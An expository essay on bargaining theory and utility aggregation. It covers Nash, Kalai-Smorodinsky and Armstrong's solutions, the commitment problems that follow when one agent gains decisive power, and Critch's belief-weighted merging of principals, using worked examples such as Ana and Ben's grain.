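# Merging two agents' utilities when one of them gains decisive power

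## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies agents who can gain by acting together but disagree about what to do with the gain. The agents may be people, firms, states or machines. Often they agree only to a single exchange. Sometimes they pool their resources and agree to make decisions jointly from then on, as when two companies merge or two factions form a government. Pooling can leave both sides better off even when they want different things, because they can do more with their combined resources than they could separately.

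But someone has to carry out the joint choices. If only one agent ends up able to do so, the other has given up its resources in exchange for a promise. Can two agents with different aims still make an efficient joint choice when one of them will control the result and could ignore the other?

Nash's classic 1950 paper, *The Bargaining Problem*, leaves out this trouble. It covers two individuals who can collaborate to mutual benefit in more than one way, but only where neither can affect the other without the other's consent, so each has a veto. But an agent that hands over its resources first and waits for its share has no veto left when the share is due.

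### Ana and Ben

In a small example, Ana and Ben each receive 30 units of some resource, such as grain, money or computing time, every period. Ben may give Ana t of his units, where t is between 0 and 30. Ana uses them together with her own, which produces 40·√(t/30) additional units.

| Ben hands over (t) | Ben keeps | Joint use adds | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 7.5 | 22.5 | 20 | 80 |
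| 15 | 15 | 28.3 | 88.3 |
| 30 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

Because of the square root, the first units Ben hands over add the most. Handing over a quarter of his stock produces half the possible gain.

The order of moves matters. The two talk first, and Ana may promise Ben a payment. Ben then chooses t. Ana now controls her own 30 units, the t units from Ben and whatever the joint use has added, and she decides what payment p Ben actually receives. At the end of the period they have:

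- Ana: 30 + t + 40·√(t/30) − p
- Ben: 30 − t + p

Adding the two lines cancels the payment, so the total depends on t, and p affects only how it is divided. Each agent cares only about its own units, and its utility is linear in them, so it values 50 units for certain the same as an even chance of 100 or nothing.

Suppose Ben hands over everything and Ana pays him p in return. He does better than his original 30 if p is above 30, and Ana does better than her original amount if p is below 70. Any payment in between leaves both better off, and a payment of 50 splits the gain equally. Nothing in the set-up obliges Ana to make such a payment.

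### The vocabulary

A *utility function* represents an agent's preferences over outcomes, and over gambles among them, with numbers. Suppose Ana likes tea best and water least, and finds coffee exactly as good as a coin toss between tea and water. If tea gets 1 and water gets 0, coffee must get 0.5. The numbers 30 for tea, 10 for water and 20 for coffee would describe her preferences equally well, because her choices do not fix the zero point or the scale. We therefore cannot tell whether Ana or Ben likes tea more by comparing their numbers.

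Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, gives the standard formal picture. Each feasible agreement is a point on a plane with one player's utility on each axis, and together these points form a set S. S is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, because the players can agree to a lottery over two agreements. Another point, s, called the *disagreement point*, represents the utilities the players get if they reach no agreement. For Ana and Ben it is (30, 30), the result of no transfer and no payment.

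The *surplus* is the agents' total gain from cooperating, relative to the disagreement point. With a full transfer it is 100 − 60 = 40 units. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, uses the term in the same way for states and armed factions, as what there is to divide minus what each side could secure on its own. Ana's and Ben's gains can be added because both are counted in the same transferable units, but utilities in general cannot be added across agents because their scales are arbitrary.

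An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no feasible alternative is better for one agent and no worse for the other. The split (30, 30) is not efficient, since (50, 50) is available. The split (50, 50) is efficient, and so is (100, 0), in which Ana keeps everything, because any change that helped Ben would make her worse off. Whether an outcome is efficient therefore doesn't depend on whether it is fair.

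*Merging* means agreeing that future choices will serve one combined objective built from both agents' utility functions. An agent's *weight* is the number its utility is multiplied by before the two utilities are added. Suppose two sisters inherit a house. Selling it gives the elder a utility of 10 and the younger 2, while keeping it gives them 4 and 7. With equal weights, selling has the higher total, 12 to 11. If the younger sister's weight is doubled, keeping has the higher total, 18 to 14. Doubling all of her utility numbers instead would have the same effect, so a weight means little until the parties have fixed the scales of their utilities. The main justification for using a weighted sum is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In the example of Ana and Ben, the two merge if they agree that Ana will run the pool for a combined objective, and p is then whatever that objective assigns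 to Ben.

*Decisive power* is the ability to impose one's preferred outcome whatever the other agent does. In Powell's model of war, for example, the winner of a fight eliminates the loser and takes everything that survives the fighting. Ana gains decisive power without a fight, once Ben has handed over all 30 units. She can then set p at any level, and Ben cannot stop her.

If Ben hands over only part of his stock, Ana cannot take the rest. *Retained control* is the power an agent keeps because it does not trust the other with all of it, even though this reduces the surplus. By keeping 22.5 units, Ben protects three quarters of his stock, and the surplus drops from 40 to 20.

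A *commitment* is a promise that the agent who made it either cannot break or would not gain by breaking. Ana's promise to pay 50 units is a commitment if a court would fine her 60 for withholding the payment, but it is only a promise if there is no such court and nothing else enforces it.

Repetition might be one such substitute, since Ana and Ben meet again every period. How much they care about later periods then matters. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. At δ = 0.9, a payment of 50 units next period is worth 45 now.

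### Honest reports and kept promises

To serve a combined objective, the agent in control has to know what the other agent wants and then act on that knowledge. The economic concept of *incentive compatibility*, which Leonid Hurwicz introduced in 1972, covers both steps. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), explains it with an imaginary mediator. Everyone reports their private information to the mediator in confidence, and the mediator then recommends an action to each of them. People can lie in their reports and disobey the recommendations. The mediator's plan is incentive compatible if each person does best by being honest and obedient, given that the others are.

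Merging two agents' utilities involves two separate constraints. The *reporting constraint* holds when no agent gains by misstating its utility function. The *honouring constraint* holds when the agent in control gains nothing by breaking the agreement. Either can fail while the other holds, as two of Myerson's examples show.

In one of them, a seller owns an object that is worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a potential buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values equally likely. A mediator proposes to ask both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, have them trade at the price halfway between. If the buyer is honest, a seller whose true value is $0 can report it and sell at $50 or $10 with equal chances, for an average profit of $30. If he claims $80 instead, he has only a half chance of selling, but at $90, so his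 average profit is $45 and he lies. Myerson assumes that both traders carry out whatever the mediator recommends as long as neither loses by it. The honouring constraint is therefore satisfied here, and the plan fails only because the seller gains by misreporting his value.

His other example has no secrets in it. An authoritarian ruler wants investors to bring capital K into his country, where it will produce output Y(K) per unit of time. The investors must earn rK to stay, r being the rate at which they discount the future, and the ruler can tax away the rest. He could also seize the capital and sell it abroad. At worst nobody would ever invest again, and he would live on Y(0), what the country produces without outside capital. He discounts the future at the rate r + b, where b is his risk of losing power for unrelated reasons. As long as his power is absolute, his promise not to seize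 the capital is credible only if

(Y(K) − rK)/(r + b) ≥ K + Y(0)/(r + b).

The left side is the value of taxing for ever, and the right side is the value of taking everything now. Myerson sets Y(K) = √(K + 12) and r = b = 0.05. The capital stock that would yield the most revenue is then 88. With that much invested, the ruler's future taxes are worth 56 to him, whereas seizure brings him the 88 plus an income worth about 35. The inequality fails for every K above zero, so investors who can do this arithmetic stay away, even though nobody has misreported anything. The ruler can bind himself by making it easier for people to organise and overthrow him, which Myerson calls liberalization. In his example the ruler does best to accept about an even chance of losing power if he tries a seizure, and he can then credibly invite an investment of 52.4. The drawback is that a false alarm may now bring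 him down too.

The 12 in the formula represents the country's natural resources. Without them, the ruler would have no income to fall back on after a seizure, and Myerson finds that the ruler could then credibly invite an investment of 44.4 without liberalizing. So whether an unscrupulous ruler keeps his word may depend on what he stands to lose.

The split also appears in *random dictatorship*, a rule that picks one agent by lottery and carries out that agent's favourite outcome. Agents gain nothing by lying about their favourite, because an agent's answer matters only if the lottery picks that agent. But suppose Ana already holds the pool of 100 units and the lottery picks Ben. Ben's favourite outcome is to get the whole pool, and Ana would have to hand it over.

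Myerson mostly describes disobedience as hidden, such as a manager quietly neglecting a project. The ruler's seizure is in plain view, as Ana's refusal to pay would be. The honouring constraint is the same whether or not others can see the breach, if they cannot punish it. Myerson also assumes a trustworthy mediator. Ana and Ben have no such outsider, and Ana, who holds the resources, has a stake in where they go.

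There is some evidence from research on war about which of the two failures does more damage in practice. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so theorists want to know why they did not settle. Powell separates informational problems, where the parties have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, from commitment problems, where they cannot bind themselves to a deal and have reasons to renege. Early formal work concentrated on information, but Powell thinks commitment explains more about long conflicts. He draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on civil wars, a quarter of which last ten years or more and a tenth over twenty-five. By then the fighters have usually formed an accurate view of each other's strength and resolve, so it is hard to see how private information could keep them fighting. Powell still calls the emphasis on commitment a research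 "bet", and he grants that some models produce long conflict from private information alone. He also thinks uncertainty may matter a good deal at the start of a war, when each side is still finding out whether it can buy the other off.

### Who has worked on the problem

Bargaining theorists in Nash's tradition ask which efficient agreement two agents should choose, and they generally assume the agents will keep it. Mechanism designers, following Hurwicz, study which plans people would comply with when they are free to lie or disobey.

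Political economists study the situations closest to Ana's, in which rulers, parties and factions make promises while in power or to get it. They draw on the political Coase theorem, the claim that without transaction costs agents should agree on efficient policies however bargaining power is divided between them. The claim fails when those in power cannot commit themselves. The laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports this, since groups reached better outcomes when the rules gave them more ways to commit. Powell also connects the difficulty of committing to what economists of the firm call the hold-up problem, in which a supplier builds a factory to suit a single buyer, who then demands a lower price.

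Writers on artificial intelligence took up the question in 2008. In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) suggested that two AIs might do better to build a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it everything they own, than to keep trading. Later that year, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) noted that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into a rational AI yet agree to merge into an irrational one. More recent work treats commitment as something AIs might acquire by technical means. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions interpretability tools, which show what is going on inside a model and could let one AI check another's commitments. It also lists things the AIs might bargain over, including the model spec of a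 jointly trained successor, which sets out how the successor should behave.

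## Combining two utility functions into one objective

Dai's proposal for merging AIs used a weighted average of their utility functions. A merged agent could instead multiply the two utilities, or always do what is best for whichever agent is worse off. The usual argument for adding them comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) and was originally about a society and its planner.

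### Harsanyi's theorem

For two agents who merge, the theorem has three premises:

- Each agent maximises expected utility, which means that it ranks gambles by their average utility, counting each outcome in proportion to its probability.
- The merged agent also maximises expected utility, with some utility function U.
- Whenever both agents are indifferent between two gambles, the merged agent is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

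It follows that U is a weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, plus a constant that has no effect on choices:

U = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + constant

The example of the two sisters who inherit a house shows why. Selling gives the elder 10 and the younger 2, and keeping the house gives them 4 and 7. Renting it out would give them 7 and 4.5, so each sister finds renting exactly as good as a coin toss between selling and keeping. The third premise then requires the merged agent to be indifferent between renting and the toss. The second requires it to rate the toss midway between selling and keeping, so it must rate renting midway too. It cannot rate renting higher for giving the sisters more equal utilities. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of options, so U can depend only on the two sisters' utilities and must change at a constant rate as either of them rises. Only weighted sums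 (plus a constant) meet these conditions. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a self-contained proof, which starts from a table of every individual's utility for every alternative.

So far the weights could be negative, so the merged agent could work against one of the two agents. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) rules this out with the stronger premise that if both agents find one option at least as good as another, the merged agent does too.

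The theorem does not determine the weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds a premise of impartiality, under which it makes no difference which individual has which level of utility. The weights are then equal, provided the scale of each utility function is already fixed.

According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a decision-maker who only nearly respects unanimous preferences still comes close to maximising a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The theorem's larger limitation is its assumption that the agents agree on probabilities. If their beliefs differ, an efficient merger may need weights that change over time.

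### Why efficiency leads to the same sum

Someone who doubts Harsanyi's premises and cares only about efficiency will still arrive at a weighted sum. Roth's set S contains every feasible pair of expected utilities. If both weights are positive, a pair with the highest weighted sum in S is efficient, because any pair that was better for one agent and no worse for the other would have a higher sum. And because S is convex, every efficient pair has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights.

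Treutlein, who writes about cooperation between agents too far apart to communicate, gives an example in which Alice controls 10 units of a resource and Bob controls 5. Alice's utility is the total number of units the two of them spend on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns. An agent who spends x units on them produces √(2x) of utility for him, and his total is the sum of what the two agents produce. If each agent spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10 (about 3.16). If each spends 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, she gets 11.3 and he gets 3.85.

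The second outcome maximises a weighted sum in which Alice's utility has a weight of about 0.52 and Bob's has a weight of 1. Alice and Bob can carry it out separately, each with their own resources, but only if they use the same weights. If Alice spent 3 units on Bob's goals and he spent only 0.7, she would still get 11.3, but he would get 3.63, because the last of her 3 units add little. Treutlein proves more generally that when agents' separate contributions add up and their frontiers are smooth, maximising different weighted sums is never efficient.

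### A cake and a coin toss

Suppose Ana and Ben merge and then have a cake to divide, and each one's utility is the amount of cake they get. The merged agent gives the whole cake to whoever has the higher weight, even if the difference is slight. If the weights are equal, every division has the same total utility, so the merged agent is indifferent between them, and a trivial side benefit, such as not having to wash a knife, could lead it to give one of them nothing.

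The two agents could toss a coin for the cake, so that each gets half a cake on average. But the expected utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes, so an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers the toss to both outcomes. A merged agent that insists on tossing because it's fairer than giving the cake to either agent is therefore not maximising expected utility. Also, once the coin has landed, the loser gains nothing by keeping to the deal.

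One response is to give up the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. This axiom requires that an agent that prefers one gamble to another keep that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. An agent that prefers the toss to either outcome violates it. Critics of the axiom think a rational agent should be able to commit itself to fairness in advance and to value a fair procedure more than its results.

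Defenders of the weighted sum reply that Ana and Ben can toss the coin before they build the merged agent. The toss decides whose utility gets the higher weight, and the agent then maximises expected utility with those weights, so it never has to prefer a lottery itself.

They also reply, more generally, that the cake is an unusually awkward case. Its frontier is a straight line, so a weighted sum is either highest at one end or the same everywhere. Most agents care less about the tenth slice than about the first, which makes the frontier bulge outwards. Suitable weights then pick out a single point between the ends, without a coin toss. If Ana's and Ben's utilities were the square roots of their shares, equal weights would split the cake in half, and doubling Ana's weight would give her four fifths of it.

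Agents with truly linear utilities may not mind getting all or nothing. Suppose the merged agent has enough ingredients for 12 cakes of the kind one agent likes, or for 10 of the kind the other likes, and each agent is equally likely to be the one whose cakes take fewer ingredients. If the merged agent splits the ingredients evenly, each agent gets either 6 cakes or 5, an average of 5.5. If it weights their utilities equally, it bakes only for the agent whose cakes take fewer ingredients, so each agent gets 12 cakes half the time and none otherwise, an average of 6.

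This works if the agents set the weights before they know who is cheaper to bake for, and if whoever ends up with nothing sticks to the deal. It also doesn't help Ana and Ben with their grain. Their frontier after a full transfer is also a straight line, so equal weights would allow a split of 99 and 1 as well as one of 50 each. To get 50 each, they have to choose that point directly.

### Choosing a point before the weights

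Rescaling two utility functions by some neutral rule and then adding them can leave one agent worse off than it would be without a deal. Treutlein gives an example in which the rule is to give both functions the same variance, a measure of how widely an agent's utilities differ across the possible outcomes. Two agents each choose between two actions, so there are four outcomes, with utilities (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Without a deal they end up at (0, 0). The variances are already equal, so the rule adds the two utilities for each outcome and selects (−1, 3), which has the highest total. The first agent would do better to refuse this deal, since it would get −1 instead of 0.

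Bargaining theorists usually work in the other direction. They pick a point by comparing it with the disagreement point, and any weights follow from that choice. Nash wanted a solution with four properties. It should be efficient. It should not depend on the zero point or scale of either utility function, nor on which agent comes first. And if some options disappear but the chosen one is still available, it should remain the choice, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Only one rule has all four. Among the feasible pairs (x₁, x₂) that leave neither agent below the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), it selects the one that maximises

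(x₁ − d₁)·(x₂ − d₂).

In the grain example, after a full transfer, the product of the gains is (x − 30)·(70 − x), where x is Ana's amount, and it is highest at x = 50. Doubling all of Ben's utility numbers would double the product everywhere and leave the maximum at x = 50, so Ana and Ben don't have to agree on a scale first. Maximizing the product still implies a weight for each agent, equal to one divided by that agent's gain. The outcome for Alice and Bob above was their Nash solution. Their gains are about 1.3 and 0.68, which again gives weights of about 0.52 to 1.

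Roth showed that the efficiency assumption can be replaced by a requirement that both agents get more than they would at the disagreement point. Nash's other conditions then single out the same rule. Treutlein reports in his literature review that models of the bargaining process also support this rule. In one version of a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two players take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is some chance that the talks break down for good. As that chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches Nash's.

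A variant of the rule allows for unequal bargaining power by giving each gain an exponent, with the exponents adding up to 1. If Ana's exponent is 3/4 and Ben's is 1/4, she gets three quarters of the surplus and they end up at (60, 40).

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, arrived at a different rule from different axioms. Let m₁ and m₂ be the most each agent could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. The rule picks the efficient point at which both agents get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

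(x₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule avoids an odd feature of Nash's rule, which can leave an agent worse off when the options available to them improve. Suppose disagreement gives Ana and Ben nothing, and they can agree on utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery over these. Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose (1, 0.7) replaces (0.75, 0.75). For any utility Ana gets, the most Ben can get is at least as high as before, and usually higher. Yet Nash's rule now picks (1, 0.7), which leaves Ben worse off. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule raises both of them from 0.75 to about 0.77.

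The property that protects Ben here is called *monotonicity*. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no rule can satisfy both monotonicity and Nash's independence condition while also meeting the other standard requirements. Among the rules that meet those other requirements, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity.

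The two rules also differ if Ben has room to store only 54 units of grain and no use for more. The limit doesn't change the result under Nash's rule, because the even split is still available. Ben can now gain at most 24 units over his original 30, while Ana can still gain 40. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule divides the surplus in that proportion, so Ana gets 55 and Ben 45. Treutlein doubts that rewarding the agent with better options makes a rule fairer. He prefers Nash's rule, partly because more models of bargaining support it.

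### Armstrong's mutual worth solution

Stuart Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013) is an attempt to find weights that reflect each agent's power. In its example, a New Republic that spans a galaxy meets a slug that owns at most one leaf. If the two merged their utilities using some abstract common scale, a sizeable part of the galaxy's output would go to the slug, which the Republic would never accept.

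Armstrong thinks that agents in a merger are really trading access to each other's decisions. He therefore gives each agent a utility of 0 at the disagreement point and a utility of 1 at c, the outcome it would get if it also controlled the other's decisions. The merged agent then maximises

(x₁ − d₁)/(c₁ − d₁) + (x₂ − d₂)/(c₂ − d₂).

The Republic could gain one leaf by controlling the slug, so one leaf counts as a full unit for the Republic. The slug could gain a galaxy. If the galaxy could produce a trillion leaves and the slug's utility is linear in leaves, one leaf counts as only a trillionth of a unit for the slug. The Republic's wishes therefore dominate the sum almost completely. The slug may even lose its own leaf, unless losing it would harm the slug more than gaining the galaxy would benefit it.

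So the rule can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a deal. Armstrong accepts this and gives an example in which one agent gets ½ and the other gets −¼. He argues that agents should still want the rule if they don't yet know whom they will meet. On his scale, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each side h, while his gives them x and y, which add up to at least 2h. Under his rule, an agent that is equally likely to be on either side can expect (x + y)/2, which is at least h. A commenter objected that x and y are in different units. A full unit is a small gain for an agent when it is the stronger party and a large one when it is the weaker party, so averaging the two overstates the agent's prospects.

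In the comments on *Gains from trade*, Dai gave two counterexamples. In the first, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice's utility is the amount she has. Bob's is also the amount he has, up to one unit. Beyond that it grows a ninth as fast, reaching its maximum of 1.1 at 1.9 units. Control over Bob would raise Alice's utility by 1, from 1 to 2, so the rule leaves her utility unscaled. Control over Alice would raise Bob's by only 0.1, from 1 to 1.1, so the rule multiplies his utility by ten. Between 1 and 1.9 units, Bob's scaled utility grows by 10/9 per unit, compared with 1 per unit for Alice. Bob ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units because he gains so little from having more than one.

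In Dai's other example, Alice and Carol both have linear utilities, and Alice is slightly richer, with, say, 11 units to Carol's 10. Control over the other is worth 10 to Alice and 11 to Carol, so a unit counts for 1/10 if it goes to Alice and 1/11 if it goes to Carol, and Alice gets all 21 units. If Carol had started with 12, she would have got everything. Another commenter pointed out that Alice would therefore refuse a windfall of 1 unit for herself and 3 for Carol, although it would benefit them both.

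Armstrong agreed with Dai's calculations but thought such cases would be rare, since real agents seldom have linear utilities in everything. He also showed that with other utility functions, a poorer agent can take everything from a richer one. That answers the objection that the richer agent always wins, but an agent that might lose everything to a poorer one has hardly more reason to agree to the merger.

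Armstrong also mentioned a restricted version that considers only outcomes in which neither agent loses. In both of Dai's examples, this version would leave everyone with what they had, because the amount to share is fixed and there is nothing to gain from a merger. Dai concluded more broadly that one of the agents will lose in some cases unless they first find an improvement for both and derive the weights from it.

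Here is what the three rules give Ana and Ben if he can store only 54 units:

| Rule | How it chooses | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | highest product of gains | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | equal fractions of the largest possible gains | 55 | 45 |
| Mutual worth | highest sum of gains, each divided by what control is worth | 46 | 54 |

Under the mutual worth rule, a unit counts almost three times as much when it goes to Ben, until his store is full, because control over Ben would bring Ana 70 more units and control over Ana would bring Ben only 24. With his limited space, Ben gets 5 fewer units under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and 4 more under Armstrong's than he would otherwise. He would clearly benefit from misstating how much he can store, but whether overstating or understating it helps him depends on the rule.

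### When the disagreement point is one agent's ideal

All three rules start from the disagreement point, and decisive power changes that point. Before Ben hands anything over, it is (30, 30), and Nash's rule gives Ana and Ben 50 each. Suppose Ben hands over all 30 units and Ana then reopens the question of payment. If they fail to agree this time, she pays nothing, so the new disagreement point is (100, 0), which is also Ana's best possible outcome.

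Because the disagreement point (100, 0) is already efficient, any other outcome would leave at least one of them worse off. Every rule that leaves neither side worse off than disagreement must therefore return (100, 0). Giving Ben more bargaining power in Nash's formula would not help him, because there is no surplus to divide.

Nash's formula normally applies only where both agents can gain. Roth later considered a weaker requirement, that neither agent lose. According to *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014), he found that the only other rule that then satisfies Nash's remaining conditions is to stay at the disagreement point whatever the alternatives. Once one agent has everything, both rules select the disagreement point.

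Armstrong's rule allows losses, but it does not help Ben, because he has no decisions left that affect Ana and control over him is worth nothing to her. As the worth of that control approaches zero, the factor by which the rule multiplies her utility grows without limit, so his utility counts for less and less by comparison.

Ana can bring this about without threatening anyone. Treutlein distinguishes two candidates for the disagreement point: the outcome where each agent pursues its own aims, and the *threat point*, where each does whatever most improves its bargaining position. For Ana the two now coincide, because keeping all the grain is both what she wants and her strongest bargaining position.

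An agent that gives everything to Ana still maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, with more weight on Ana's than on Ben's, so we could not use Harsanyi's theorem to detect the problem either.

*A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) offers a way to describe what Ben has lost. It measures a player's power by how much the outcome would change if that player had different preferences. In one example, the first player receives a whole cake with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the second player proposes a division, and neither player gets any cake if the first rejects it. The second player proposes to keep it all, and the first accepts, since refusing would also bring nothing. The first player gets nine tenths of the cake on average but has no power, because the outcome would be the same whatever that player wanted.

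Ben's power is also zero once Ana has the grain. She might still give him 50 units out of generosity, but the amount would depend on her preferences, not his. He can bargain for 50 only while he has his own 30 units.

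## How differing beliefs shift a merged agent's weights toward one side

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the two agents agree on how likely each outcome is. Critch dropped this assumption in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). He imagined two parties, perhaps companies or states, that build a machine to act for both. They want different things and expect the machine to encounter different things. If the machine keeps fixed weights, the parties miss an agreement that both would prefer. To be Pareto efficient, the machine must shift weight toward the party whose beliefs better predicted what it observed.

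*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restated the result for *principals*, the parties an agent acts for. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) added an experiment.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

All three papers use the same example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either halve a cake or give all of it to one of them. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake is worth 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

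If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This is in effect a bet, and both prefer it to sharing because both expect to win.

A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Bob if r is below 1/3, halves it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to Alice if r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose between them by colour, but Alice would never get more than half.

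### The recursion

A *policy* tells the machine what to do after every possible series of observations. Before the machine starts, efficiency still leads to a weighted sum. Because the principals can mix policies by lottery, an efficient policy maximises w₁·E₁[u₁] + w₂·E₂[u₂] for some fixed weights. But each principal works out its own expected utility with its own probabilities. A series of observations that Alice thought likely and Bob thought unlikely counts for a lot in her average and for little in his. If the machine then meets that series, it should choose the action x that maximises

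w₁·P₁(o | a)·E₁[u₁ | o, a, x] + w₂·P₂(o | a)·E₂[u₂ | o, a, x].

The symbols mean the following:

- o is everything the machine has observed so far, and a is the list of actions it has taken.
- w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, which are not negative and add up to 1.
- P₁(o | a) is the probability that the first principal's original beliefs gave to those observations, if the machine took those actions. P₂(o | a) is the same for the second principal.
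- E₁[u₁ | o, a, x] is the first principal's expected utility if the machine now does x and follows the policy afterwards. It uses the first principal's own beliefs, updated on what has happened. E₂ is the same for the second.

The expectations depend on what the machine will do later, so the calculation is recursive, starting from the last step and working backwards. If the principals share all their beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and have no effect on the choice. The weights then stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

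With equal starting weights and a red cake, Alice's weight is nine times Bob's. If we leave out the common factor of one half, giving her the cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. A small disagreement may produce no bet. If Alice and Bob were only 60% sure of their colours, giving Alice the red cake would score 18 and halving it would still score 20, so the robot would always halve the cake.

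The machine judges what is good for Alice by her beliefs and what is good for Bob by his, without forming a compromise opinion about the facts. Critch's proof still treats this as a single agent's problem. A hidden coin, with odds of w₁ to w₂, decides both which principal is right about the world and whose utility function counts. As observations come in, the machine updates its estimate of how the coin fell, and the updated odds are the shifted weights. The coin is fictitious, but Critch suggests that people who implicitly make decisions this way might feel that they were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world.

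### Five signals in a row

Suppose Ana and Ben leave their pool of 100 units with a machine that gives them equal starting weights. It will divide the pool after observing a series of signals, such as whether each of five harvests beats a forecast. Both regard the signals as independent, but Ana thinks each has a 0.8 probability of being positive, while Ben thinks the probability is 0.2.

The ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's grows by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4 each time the signal appears and shrinks by the same factor each time it doesn't. After five appearances in a row, the ratio is 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1.

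If their utilities are linear in grain, as in the original example, Ana gets the whole pool after a single signal. The table shows what Ben gets if both of them instead value each additional unit of grain less than the last.

| Signals in a row | Ana's weight to Ben's | Ben's units if utility is the square root | Ben's units if utility is the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 | 50 |
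| 1 | 4 to 1 | 5.9 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

An efficient agreement that began with equal weights has made Ana nearly decisive, without her seizing anything or breaking a promise. Ben accepted it because he thought the chance of five signals in a row was about 1 in 3,000, while the chance of no signals, which would have left him with almost everything, was about 1 in 3.

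The winner need not have been right about the odds. If the signal really appears half the time, Ana and Ben are equally wrong. But over 100 harvests, the number of appearances will often differ from the number of non-appearances by about 10, which changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

The ratio can grow without limit because neither agent learns from the signals. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about agents who do learn. Two agents who watch the same data forever will eventually make the same predictions, provided that neither gave zero probability to anything the other thought possible. Once their predictions agree, the weights stop changing.

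Ana and Ben fail this condition because she is certain that the signal will appear 80% of the time in the long run, and he is certain of 20%. Suppose instead that after n harvests, k of them with the signal, Ana's estimate for the next one is (4 + k)/(5 + n) and Ben's is (1 + k)/(5 + n). They still start at 0.8 and 0.2, but five signals in a row now raise the ratio only to 56 to 1. If the signal does appear 80% of the time, the ratio eventually settles near 64 to 1. By then Ben makes nearly the same predictions as Ana, but he does not regain the weight he lost.

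### The frozen lake experiment

Desai and colleagues tested a machine of this kind in FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time to reach a goal. The first principal wants the machine to reach goal 1 and is certain that every move works. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and thinks each move has a 0.2 probability of slipping on the ice to the wrong neighbouring square.

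The machine was first placed in a world where every move works. It started toward goal 2, but by the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned toward goal 1. Each successful move had a probability of 1 under the first principal's beliefs and 0.8 under the second's, so eight of them multiplied the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 1/0.8⁸, or about 6.

When the same policy ran in the slippery world, its first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the machine headed for goal 2. Under this rule, a principal that is certain of an outcome can lose all its weight after a single contrary observation.

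To estimate how the losing side would see its prospects, the researchers ran 100 simulations at each point on the path, in a world that fitted the loser's beliefs, and averaged the rewards. In the first run, the second principal's expected reward held up until the ninth frame and then fell sharply. In the other run, the first principal could see after one move that the machine would never reach its goal.

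Desai and colleagues ran this test because a party in that position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Their simulated principals could not leave, so the experiment can show when the temptation arises but not how a principal would respond. Because it consisted of two runs on one small grid, it mainly confirms that the program behaves in line with the theorem.

### Whether the bet is a real gain

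Alice and Bob cannot both be right to expect 27 units of utility from the bet, because it produces only 30 in total, whatever the chance of a red cake. Halving the cake produces 40. The bet is efficient only in the sense that each of them prefers it given their own beliefs.

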